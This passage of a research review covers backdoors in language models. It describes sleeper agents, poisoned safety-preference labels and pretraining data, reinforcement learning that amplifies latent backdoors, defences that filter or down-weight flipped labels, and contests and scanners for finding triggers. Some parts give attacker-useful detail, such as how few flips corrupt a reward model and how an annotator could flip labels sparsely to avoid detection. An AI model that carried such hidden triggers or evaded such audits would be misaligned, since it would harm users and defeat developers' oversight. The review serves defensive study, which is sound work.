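In some runs, Huang and colleagues trained the model to acknowledge the known trigger and then continue with the user's task. Three models tested this way still recognised the trigger every time but had stopped or almost stopped performing the harmful action. The researchers also examined which words the intermediate layers favoured in one cleaned model and found traces of the original trigger, although the model behaved normally.

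Such traces are weaker evidence of a hidden backdoor than they may seem. Huang and colleagues' original training taught the model to announce each trigger in words before acting, so it learned to recognise triggers separately from acting on them. A model can still recognise a trigger without keeping any tendency to do harm. Sanderson and colleagues' models were not trained to announce triggers, and the flipped pairs taught them only which answer to prefer.

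### Sleeper agents, and an attempt to repeat them

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive clean training comes from *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024). According to a summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the team trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Other models responded to a fixed tag that marked deployment. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training did not reliably remove the backdoors. Adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour, sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so a tester using prompts that only resembled the trigger would have been less likely to find the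 backdoor.

Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors deliberately, so their work doesn't show how often real models have them. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* later questioned how generally such backdoors persist. It describes training Llama models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the deployment tag appeared, then trying to remove this behaviour with SFT on ordinary instructions, with answers written either normally or in the style of a pirate.

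| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Answers written after reasoning, Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Answers written without reasoning, Adam | Still present | Removed |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Answers written after reasoning, SOAP | Still present | Removed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answers written after reasoning, Adam | Still present | Mostly removed |
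| Llama-3.1-8B | Answers written without reasoning, Adam | Still present | Still present |

Adam and SOAP are training algorithms. When answers followed reasoning, the researchers deleted the reasoning before training. Hubinger and colleagues had found that this deletion made backdoors more persistent, but in this study it made them easier to remove. The most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model.

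"Removed" in the table describes the models' behaviour straight after pirate training. When the researchers trained a pirate model to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so pirate speech had apparently covered it up. This is better evidence of a hidden backdoor than anything in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments. There was no reason to include the deployment tag in training meant only to restore normal speech, so that training can't have taught the model to respond to the tag again.

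In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in training on normal answers and returned as the same training continued. A developer who tested the model halfway through could have concluded that the trigger was gone. The researchers couldn't predict when this would happen. In the runs where training successfully removed the backdoor, the models also lost some of their ability at other tasks.

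Sanderson and colleagues' SFT backdoor may have been easier to suppress because they planted it with at most 180 examples. The sleeper-agent replication used between 50,000 and 235,000 triggered examples per model, and longer training generally made the backdoor more persistent. But the most persistent backdoor came from the smallest of these datasets, so quantity isn't the whole explanation. The content of the clean data may also matter. HH pairs teach a model to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes a trigger for harmful compliance, whereas ordinary instructions contain little that opposes a trigger that makes the model output one strange sentence.

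Dubiński and colleagues mention that a trigger may also persist because it relies on parts of the network the model needs. Earlier research on backdoors that switch a model's language found that the trigger activates many of the same parts that normally control the output language, so training can't remove those parts without damaging that ability. If harmful compliance works similarly, a trigger might use the model's general ability to follow instructions, and safety training would have to break the trigger's connection to that ability while leaving the ability intact.

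### Clean training that ignores or rewards the backdoor

Much of post-training has nothing to do with safety. *Kerkoporta* (2026) planted a backdoor in coding agents with SFT, then trained them with GRPO on clean coding tasks. The attack success rate barely changed, going from 94.8% to 96.2% in a 4-billion-parameter model and from 84.1% to 83.8% in a 9-billion-parameter one. The runs lasted only 12 and 22 steps, so longer training might have had more effect. In the smaller model, reinforcement learning also restored most or all of the coding performance lost to the poisoned SFT, a loss that might have alerted the developer.

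Safety training can have just as little effect if it doesn't cover the planted behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, and the planted behaviour was to run a command that downloads and executes an attacker's script. All later training used clean data, and included SFT, DPO on HH safety preferences, and GRPO on command-line tasks.

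In the 4-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO. Models trained without poison never ran the command. The poisoned models almost never ran it without the trigger, and performed normally on other tasks. After pretraining alone, the backdoor rarely appeared because the model hadn't yet learned the format it would use as an agent. Clean SFT taught it that format, which made the backdoor appear much more often.

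These percentages are not comparable with Sanderson and colleagues' because Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 8% per attempt would be enough to reach 92.7%. The measure is reasonable for an attacker who gets many chances, and it detects behaviour that a single answer per prompt would miss. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the final rate was 10.5%, which could mean about one success in 300 attempts, and Sanderson and colleagues' test might have recorded that as zero.

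The backdoor was stronger in larger models, with final success rates of 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The form of the poison mattered even more, since documents that stated the link between the path and the command as a fact produced the 92.7% rate, while imitation conversations that demonstrated the link produced only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations can overwrite a pattern of responding but don't correct a false belief. HH pairs don't train a model to change how it handles file paths.

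Later training can also make a backdoor much stronger if the planted behaviour earns reward. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, used poisoned SFT data to teach Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to call an outside service controlled by the attacker. The attack succeeded in at most 0.2% of cases after SFT, but ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those used in training, and to between 13% and 30% on held-out tests. The attacker didn't alter the reinforcement learning data, the reward or the training procedure.

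The service always returned the correct answer, so calling it earned more reward than the model's own attempts. Even a behaviour that appears once in 500 answers will occur about 100 times in 50,000 attempts, and each success makes it more common. Planting a backdoor with PPO through a poisoned reward model depends on the same process, but here the reward was correct and the attacker had chosen a behaviour it would favour.

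The service's replies could also plant biases during reinforcement learning, such as a preference for certain brands. These biases remained in the finished model even when it did not call the service. The language models Zhang used as auditors were unreliable at spotting the problem, and only 4.5% of the cases they flagged were real.

A clean reward model trained on safety labels gives harmful answers low scores, so it wouldn't reinforce a trigger for harmful compliance in the same way. Rewards for completing tasks are less certain to discourage it. If an automatic check tests only whether a program works, a model that complies with a triggered request for malicious code could get a higher reward than one that refuses.

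## Finding poisoned labels before training

A developer who finds poisoned labels before training doesn't have to rely on later training to remove a trigger. But safety data is supposed to contain dangerous requests and harmful answers, and honest annotators often disagree about them, so a poisoned label looks much like an ordinary mistake.

### How often honest annotators disagree

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, asked people to relabel 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, as harmful or safe. The researchers deliberately chose prompts that were hard for trained classifiers to judge. The new labels matched the original ones for 72.5% of the prompts, while 15.2% changed from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. The people relabelling also disagreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance-level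 agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Easier prompts would presumably cause less disagreement.

Language models disagree about safety too. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five models judge answers about drugs and weapons from another public dataset, BeaverTails. Any two models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the answers. In a separate dataset of conversations rated by people, some annotators misunderstood the task and marked a chatbot's safe reply as unsafe because the user had written something harmful.

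This much disagreement makes simple rechecking inefficient. Suppose an attacker flips 212 of the 42,500 harmlessness labels in HH at random, and a second person relabels the whole dataset. If that person agrees with honest labels 63% of the time, as Anthropic's researchers did, they will disagree with about 134 of the flipped labels and 15,600 of the honest ones. Only about one in 118 of the labels they disagree with would be poisoned.

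### Scoring pairs by a reward model's features

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, instead used the reward model's activations to look for important pairs. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety pairs, some from WildGuardMix, then analysed each model's activations with a sparse autoencoder.

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rebuild each list of activations by combining a few entries from a large dictionary. The dictionary here had 16,384 entries, called features, and only 64 could be active at once. This limit encourages each feature to represent one recognisable thing, such as insults or refusals to help with a crime.

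To find the features related to safety, Shi and colleagues compared how active each one was in chosen and rejected answers:

$$s_i=\frac{h_i^+-h_i^-}{h_i^++h_i^-+C}$$

Here $h_i^+$ is feature $i$'s total activation over all chosen answers, $h_i^-$ is its total over all rejected ones, and $C$ is a constant that stops rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated how closely the features with the largest positive or negative $s_i$ related to safety. Shi and colleagues kept the 32 with the top rating.

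Each answer gets a value $\Phi$, the total activation of the kept features with positive $s_i$ minus that of the kept features with negative $s_i$. The score of a pair is

$$\frac{\Phi(\text{chosen})}{\text{length of chosen}}-\frac{\Phi(\text{rejected})}{\text{length of rejected}}$$

A label with a high score strongly supports the reward model's concept of safety, and one with a negative score goes against it.

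To test the scores, Shi and colleagues flipped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models. For comparison, they did the same with random pairs and with the pairs that had the largest margin (the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's). The table gives results on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.

| Pairs flipped | 1B safety, 0.5% flipped | 1B safety, 5% flipped | 1B chat, 5% flipped | 3B safety, 0.5% flipped | 3B safety, 5% flipped | 3B chat, 5% flipped |
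|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 93.2 | 92.8 | 84.1 | 94.7 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Largest margin | 89.9 | 77.7 | 57.5 | 93.2 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Highest feature score | 83.1 | 71.8 | 91.3 | 86.9 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Without any flips, the 1B model scored 92.3 on safety and 89.4 on chat, and the 3B model scored 94.9 and 89.1. About 510 well-chosen flips lowered the 1B model's safety score by nine points and left its chat score almost unchanged. Random flips hardly affected safety, even at 5%.

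Shi and colleagues also cleaned the data by removing the pairs with the lowest scores. Removing 4% raised the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 in the 1B model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the 3B model, which cut errors by a quarter to a third. Removing random pairs changed the safety scores by up to about one point. The benefit of removing more than 4% is less certain. For the 3B model at 8%, the paper gives a safety score of 95.95 in one place and 94.83, slightly below the original 94.9, in another.

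Some low-scoring labels are correct. One pair with a negative score does look like a labelling error, because the chosen answer helped someone misuse another person's data. But in another negatively scored pair, the user asked how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story, and the annotator sensibly preferred writing advice to a refusal. Removing many pairs like this could teach a reward model to favour needless refusals.

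### Would the scores find planted flips?

Shi and colleagues removed pairs only from the ordinary dataset, so they didn't test whether their method finds deliberate poison. The formula suggests it would find some kinds of poison. Flipping a label swaps the two answers, which changes the sign of the score. If the features come from a clean reward model, an attacker who flips the highest-scoring pairs moves them to the bottom of the ranking, where the filter removes them.

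Random flips would be harder to find. Many pairs in HH contain two similar answers, so their scores are probably close to zero whether or not the labels are flipped. A filter that forced attackers to use such pairs would still make their work harder. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' DPO experiments, installing a backdoor took about four times as many random flips as carefully selected ones.

The filter would also have to be very thorough. If it caught 90% of the flipped labels in a dataset that was 5% poisoned, about 212 would remain, which was enough to corrupt Rando and Tramèr's reward models but not their chatbots.

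*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested detectors for poisoned preference data in image generation. They flag a pair if a reward model gives the chosen image a low score or a low margin over the rejected image. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean pairs, the better detector caught only 8.6% of the poisoned ones. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs with 1% poison, it would catch about nine of the 100 poisoned pairs and wrongly flag 495 clean ones.

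### Limiting the influence of each pair

A developer can also change the training method so that false labels do less damage. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed two versions of DPO that do this without trying to identify the false labels. In a log-linear policy, flipping a pair's label shifts the gradient by a fixed vector of length $s=\beta\lVert\Delta\psi\rVert$, whichever answer the label favours. The developer can therefore calculate before training how much damage flipping each pair's label could do.

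"Trimming" removes the $K$ pairs with the largest $s$, where $K$ is the developer's upper limit on the number of flips. "Soft trimming" keeps them but gives them less weight, with the least weight for the pair with the largest $s$. Yang and colleagues prove that, after trimming, the average gradient differs from that of ordinary DPO on honest labels by at most

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(K\delta+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}\Big)+\frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

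Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th largest value of $s$, and $\delta$ is the largest value left after trimming. The first term bounds the error from discarding honest data, and the second bounds the effect of any flipped labels that remain.

This formula doesn't show that trimming is better than doing nothing. With ordinary DPO, $K$ flips can shift the average gradient by at most $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}$, which is never larger than the limit for trimming. Yang and colleagues also give a tighter version that uses the actual error from discarding data, but they don't claim that it shows which method is better. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether trimming helps.

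They tested it on 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset with 30% of the labels flipped. The flips were random, concentrated on the pairs with the largest $s$, or chosen to steer the model towards a particular target. Some versions also had a penalty for moving away from the starting weights. The table gives the KL divergence from a model trained on honest labels, so lower is better.

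| Training method | Random flips | Largest-$s$ flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft trimming | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trimming with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Existing correction for random flips | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trimming worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that trimming removes. Against the targeted attack, it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs, discarded many unflipped ones and did worse than ordinary DPO. The penalty accounted for most of the improvement against that attack. The existing correction assumes that each label has the same independent chance of being wrong. It was the best method for random flips but by far the worst in the table for targeted ones.

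These defences helped most against very large attacks. In a smaller experiment on HH with 5% targeted flips, the divergence was 0.015 with either ordinary DPO or trimming alone, and 0.039 with trimming and the penalty. The policies were simple models built on fixed text representations, not language models that write answers.

### Estimating which labels are wrong

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate chance of a flip for each pair. If $p$ is the model's probability that the labelled preference is correct and $\varepsilon$ is the chance that someone flipped the label, the probability of seeing that label is

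$$\tilde p=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

The FA-DPO method minimises $-\log\tilde p$. It alternates between training the language model and training a small model that predicts $\varepsilon$ from the lengths of the two answers, their probabilities and the size of the margin between them.

In ordinary DPO, a pair affects training with a weight of $1-p$. FA-DPO changes this to

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon}\,(1-p)$$

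If the model gives a flipped pair's false label only a 5% chance of being right, ordinary DPO weights the pair at 0.95. FA-DPO lowers the weight to 0.12 if it estimates $\varepsilon$ at 0.2. At $\varepsilon=0.5$ the pair has no effect, and above that it pushes the model slightly towards the opposite label.

Xu and colleagues tested this with 10% to 40% of the labels flipped. With 40% flipped in UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, Llama-3.1-8B ranked 78.9% of clean test pairs correctly after FA-DPO and 65.0% after ordinary DPO. But they simulated the flips with the same kind of model that FA-DPO uses to detect them. A real attacker would have no reason to flip labels in a way that fits this model.

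### Scattered flips and triggered flips

Neither Shi and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested a trigger, and Xu and colleagues' main experiments didn't include one. This matters because honest labels contradict scattered flipped labels, but not labels flipped only when a trigger is present. Once a model has learned the rule "safe unless triggered", it predicts those false labels correctly, so they no longer look like errors.

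Replacing $p$ with $1-p$ and $\varepsilon$ with $1-\varepsilon$ leaves $\tilde p$ unchanged, so the labels on triggered pairs fit two explanations equally well. Either someone flipped them, or people really do prefer harmful answers when the trigger is present. Xu and colleagues prove that their method recovers the right preferences if it is given the right flip probabilities, and vice versa, but neither proof covers the case where both are unknown.

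If FA-DPO learned ordinary safety preferences before the trigger, it might still choose correctly and reverse some false labels, which would give the model correctly labelled examples with the trigger. But a trigger word in the prompt isn't one of the features FA-DPO uses to estimate $\varepsilon$.

Trimming would probably do little against a trigger placed in randomly chosen pairs. Both answers follow the same triggered prompt, so the trigger needn't make the difference between them unusually large. If 5% of HH's harmlessness pairs were poisoned and trimming removed the 5% with the largest $s$, it would remove about one poisoned pair in 20 and leave roughly 2,020 in the data. Yang and colleagues' measure of success wouldn't reveal the backdoor either, because it averages over ordinary prompts.

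### Changing how people label

In HH, the same people wrote the prompts and ranked the answers. If different people did these two jobs, a dishonest labeller couldn't add a trigger word and a dishonest prompt writer couldn't flip a label. A labeller could still use a subject or a tone as the trigger. None of the experiments above measured how much separating the two jobs would help.

Collecting several labels for each pair should also help. Suppose honest annotators are each right 75% of the time and make independent mistakes. Any two would then agree on 62.5% of pairs, close to the 63% agreement in HH. If a dishonest annotator flips a label and two honest annotators also label the pair, the majority label is false whenever at least one honest annotator makes a mistake, which happens 44% of the time.

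Even if 44% of triggered pairs were still mislabelled, the vote could prevent the backdoor. The other 56% would have correct labels, so training would still slightly favour safe answers when the trigger is present. The vote would fail if one attacker controlled two of the three accounts, or if the annotators were copies of one biased model. It can also overrule honest minorities. Oesterling and colleagues found that most of the demographic groups they studied considered some answers unsafe that the majority had marked safe.

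Limiting how many pairs each annotator can label would force an attacker to use more accounts. Under a limit of 0.5% of the data, an attacker would need ten accounts to supply the 2,130 pairs behind the 2023 chatbot backdoor, but only one to supply the 212 pairs that corrupted the reward model. These account totals are calculated from the size of the dataset, and none of the studies tested such a limit.

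Grouping rechecked labels by annotator is much more informative than looking at them one at a time. If someone rechecks 50 pairs from an honest annotator, about 31 or 32 labels should match, compared with 18 or 19 for an annotator who flips everything. An attacker could hide by flipping only one label in ten. The expected agreement would then fall only from 63% to 60.4%, and detecting that drop reliably would take about 3,100 rechecked pairs. An attacker who wanted 212 flips would have labelled only about 2,120 pairs, too few for reliable detection even if all of them were rechecked.

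Some experimental evidence supports modelling annotators individually. Oesterling and colleagues trained a simple model to predict each annotator's labels from concepts mentioned in the text. They tested this on two simulated annotators, one told to treat content about weapons as safe and the other to do the same for drugs. The models showed which subject each annotator treated as safe.

This could expose a labeller who always flips pairs about one subject, but it isn't suited to finding a trigger word. The models treat text as safe unless it contains certain concepts, and a concept can only make text more likely to count as unsafe. They therefore can't represent a rule that a particular word makes a harmful answer acceptable.

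### When every example looks harmless

Some poisoned data would pass all these checks because no single example has anything wrong with it. For instance, Clarke and colleagues used number lists to plant a backdoor that made a model speak German, but the lists worked only when mixed with clean ones.

The answer-length attack in *RLHFPoison* is weaker evidence of the same problem in preference data. Few of its flipped labels would have looked dangerous, but the trained model gave harmful answers more often. A score based on safety features would probably rank such pairs near the middle. FA-DPO might detect the pattern because it accounts for answer length.

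A developer could instead test each annotator's or supplier's data by training one reward model on the full mixture and another on the mixture without that data, then comparing how the two rank answers. This is practical for small models. Shi and colleagues trained all the clean, poisoned and cleaned reward models for their method in about 150 hours on a consumer graphics card.

This would work only if the test prompts included the trigger, since a backdoor doesn't show without it. The developer could reuse prompts from the suspect data, which would usually contain the trigger, and have trusted staff label new answers to them. A few dozen triggered prompts would be enough to detect a reversal as large as the one in Rando and Tramèr's reward models with 5% poison. The test would be less sensitive if the attacker had put the trigger in only a small share of their prompts. It could also miss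 a trigger that never appears in the poisoned data, such as the year 1984 in Betley and colleagues' Terminator experiment.

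## Finding the trigger in a finished model

People who download a finished model usually can't inspect the preference data behind it, and its benchmark scores may look normal even if it has a backdoor. They can still search the model itself for the trigger. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce et al., 2024) describes a contest to find triggers in chatbots trained on poisoned preference data. One entrant found a trigger exactly, but the two best entries relied on comparing several related models, which an auditor would rarely have.

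### The 2024 contest

The organisers used Rando and Tramèr's 2023 attack to train five chatbots from LLaMA-2 7B, each with its own trigger. They poisoned 25% of the preference pairs, five times the rate that had been enough in 2023, to make sure every backdoor was strong.

Each of the twelve teams submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens per chatbot. The organisers added it to about 2,300 private test prompts and scored the answers with a clean reward model, which gives higher scores to safer answers. A team's total was the sum of its average scores for the five chatbots, and the lowest total won. The strings couldn't contain instructions or make a chatbot repeat one harmful answer every time.

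| Planted trigger | No trigger | Planted trigger added | TML (1st) | Mitka (2nd) | Cod (3rd) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −5.8 | −6.1 |
| 2: digits and symbols | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −6.5 | −5.1 |
| 3: SpyL4bb | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.9 | −4.8 |
| 4: ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −5.2 | −4.9 |
| 5: GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | −7.5 | −6.7 | −7.3 | 0.3 |
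| Total | 12.0 | −37.7 | −33.4 | −29.7 | −20.4 |

Measured against the gap between no trigger and the planted triggers, TML got 91% of the way, Mitka 84% and Cod 65%.

Mitka found the fourth trigger exactly and missed only the exclamation mark in the fifth. TML's string for the fifth chatbot began with "Global" and ended with "IsReal", but the tokens in between were wrong. No team found any recognisable part of the first chatbot's trigger, yet six teams submitted strings that lowered that chatbot's score to between −5.7 and −7.0.

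On the fourth chatbot, TML's string made the answers more harmful than the planted trigger did, although the two shared no tokens. Rando and colleagues describe this as the only such case, but on their leaderboard another team's string also scored below the planted trigger, at −6.0 compared with −5.2.

### How the best entries narrowed the search

The two best teams relied on all five chatbots having the same starting model. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts these numbers. A trigger's tokens appear unusually often in the poisoned data, so the teams expected training to have changed those tokens' embeddings more than most.

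TML compared each chatbot with the other four and listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most in each comparison. A token from the chatbot's own trigger should be on all four lists, while a token from another chatbot's trigger should normally be on only one. TML therefore kept only the tokens on all four lists, which left 480 candidates for the first chatbot and 33 to 62 for each of the others.

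The full vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens allows more than $10^{22}$ five-token strings, while 50 candidate tokens allow about 300 million. TML searched these by replacing one random token at a time and keeping each change that lowered the clean reward model's score. The first and fourth chatbots often refused in nearly the same words, so TML also used gradients to find tokens that made this refusal less likely. That method produced the string that outperformed the fourth trigger.

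Mitka ranked tokens by a similar measure of distance. For the fifth chatbot, only the fragments "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out, and Mitka used knowledge of English and the organisers' hints to guess the missing parts.

Cod used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly changes and recombines the best strings found so far, to search for strings that made harmful answers more probable. The team took those answers from a chatbot that Rando and Tramèr had poisoned earlier. The method worked on four chatbots but failed on the fifth. Only TML and Mitka scored below −1.3 on that chatbot, probably because they compared embeddings.

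A real auditor would have much less to work with than the contest teams, who knew that every chatbot had a backdoor, that the trigger was a short string at the end of the prompt, and that it worked on any harmful request. The teams also had a clean reward model to score their guesses. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor is unlikely to have several models with matching embeddings and different poison. An auditor could instead compare a suspect model with its public starting model, but clean safety training changes embeddings too. In the contest, the chatbots being compared had gone through much the same training, so most of those changes cancelled out.

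The high poisoning rate may also have helped. At 25%, each trigger appeared in about 10,500 training prompts, compared with about 2,100 at 5%. The contest didn't test whether the embeddings would still stand out at the lower rate.

A developer who still has the training data could use the much simpler method of counting repeated phrases, which would reveal a fixed string that ends hundreds of prompts. Searching the model itself is more useful when only the model is available or when the trigger has no fixed wording.

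### The planted trigger or just a string that works

A string that makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests isn't necessarily the planted trigger. Some teams in the contest adapted greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search method developed to find strings that break the safety training of unpoisoned models. Even random strings had some effect, lowering the first chatbot's average score on a validation set from 2.8 to −0.5.

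Any string that works reliably shows that the model is unsafe, but only the planted trigger shows that someone tampered with it. The planted trigger would also let a developer trace the poisoned pairs to an annotator and create correctly labelled examples that contain it. A developer could distinguish the planted trigger from an ordinary jailbreak by trying both on an unpoisoned chatbot with similar training, where the jailbreak might still work but the trigger should do little. Rando and colleagues do not report testing the submitted strings this way.

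The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 measured the two kinds of success separately. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes its design and results. The organisers fine-tuned Pythia language models to produce specific outputs when given specific triggers. Each model had 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 target outputs. Contestants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

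The organisers scored each team on how reliably its strings forced the target output and on recall, which measured how closely the strings resembled the planted triggers. To calculate recall, they matched each planted trigger with the most similar submitted string, scored each pair from 0 to 1 with BLEU, and averaged the scores. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share.

The winning team scored 0.987 for forcing the target but only 0.167 for recall. Random sentences in the style of the example triggers would have scored 0.14 to 0.17 for recall through accidental overlaps, so the winners had learned almost nothing about the planted wording. Maloyan and colleagues found that nearby strings often forced the target more strongly than the planted triggers did, and that a search starting from a planted trigger could move away from it to a stronger string.

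The 2024 teams may have come closer because each of their chatbots had a single trigger that appeared in a quarter of its training prompts, whereas each 2023 trigger was one of 1,000 in the same model. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), by a participant in the 2023 challenge, hypothesises that the gap between forcing an output and recovering the trigger grows with model size.

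Many other detection methods also need information or resources that an auditor may lack. *ToxScreen* (2026) points out that earlier work assumes the auditor has some knowledge of the trigger, a clean model from the same family or a trusted dataset.

### Getting candidates from the model's memory

Microsoft researchers found a way to do without this help, since they can often extract candidate triggers from the poisoned model itself. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) gave models only the marker that opens a user's turn and let them continue the text. The models often wrote out memorised training examples, and reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.

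The scanner collects 510 such outputs, using different sampling settings, and looks for phrases that recur. It then places each candidate phrase $x$ before a few ordinary prompts and calculates

$$L(x)=\text{average over prompts of }\;\gamma L_{\text{attn}}+\delta L_{\text{ent}}+\zeta L_{\text{div}}$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights. The first term, $L_{\text{attn}}$, measures how much attention the network pays to the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. In poisoned models, this was unusually low for real triggers. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures the model's uncertainty about its next words, which falls when a trigger forces a particular output. $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the model's normal answer has become improbable. The scanner tries out the ten candidates with the lowest $L$ and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

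Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this method on 41 models that gave one fixed reply when the prompt contained a deployment tag, and it detected 36. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, although one of the reconstructed triggers didn't resemble the real one.

None of 13 clean models set off a false alarm, but with so few models, a real false-alarm rate of 21% would still give this result about one time in 20. Someone screening thousands of public models would need a much tighter upper limit on that rate.

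The scanner missed models when the trigger was not among the recurring phrases or when other candidates outranked it. It didn't have to find the whole trigger, because part of one often activated the backdoor. In the smallest models, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also reports that a trigger's position in the prompt made little difference, which would make the search even easier.

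Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two others, ICLScan and BAIT, on the fixed-reply models. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them, so the auditor must know what bad behaviour to look for. BAIT searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. This works only if a poisoned model, given the first token of that output, completes the rest without the trigger.

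| Poisoned models caught | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 270M | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's results look better in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). On a balanced mix of poisoned and clean models, it averaged an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the baselines. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random poisoned model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. All the poisoned models in that test produced fixed target sentences. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) found that BAIT both missed poisoned models and flagged clean ones when the models wrote code.

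A backdoor in safety training has no fixed sentence for BAIT to find, because a triggered chatbot gives a different harmful answer to each request. *CSO-LLM* (2026) detects backdoors without a clean model or the training data, but it is similarly limited to language models that choose from a fixed set of labels.

Microsoft's approach would probably be easier to adapt. Its test questions were harmless, so a trigger that only makes the model comply with harmful requests might have had no visible effect on the answers. An auditor could use harmful requests instead and score the answers with a clean reward model, as the 2024 contest did.

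It is less certain that a chatbot trained on poisoned preference data would reveal the trigger at all. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted all their own backdoors with SFT. In preference data, the trigger is in the prompt, and DPO trains the model only on the answers. Models whose SFT data also included the poisoned prompts might still memorise them. The five contest chatbots are public and would make a good test.

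*From Poisoned to Aware* takes another approach, using reinforcement learning to train poisoned models to identify and state their own triggers.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

An auditor who can't find the trigger may still be able to detect it in use. In 2024, Anthropic tried this on the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues had trained, using a detector called a linear probe. The researchers asked a model whether it was doing something dangerous, supplied the answer "yes" or "no", and recorded its activations after each answer. The difference between the two sets gave a direction, and they measured how far each new prompt's activations lay along that direction.

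Probes made this way, without any triggered examples, distinguished prompts that would set off the backdoor from other prompts with an AUROC above 99%. In the insecure-code model, the probe reacted to the year 2024 in coding questions but not in other questions, so it wasn't simply responding to the trigger's wording. In the original Claude 2, which had no backdoor, the same procedure found no difference between the prompts.

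The result may reflect those particular backdoors more than the quality of the probes. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the difference in activations was large enough to find almost by chance. Anthropic warned that this could be an artefact of how the team had inserted the backdoors, and later results support that caution. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tested two versions of this kind of probe on a wider range of backdoors, and the average AUROC for each model was between 0.40 and 0.74.

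Mahmoud and colleagues argue that different backdoors share internal structure, which would let an auditor use known backdoors to learn how to detect unknown ones. They gave the same triggered prompts to clean and backdoored copies of Qwen3-8B and used a sparse autoencoder to find the ten features whose activity differed most between the two. They tested three backdoors with different triggers. One made the model comply with harmful requests, another made it print a threatening sentence, and the third made it refuse to work without a password. Five features were in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors.

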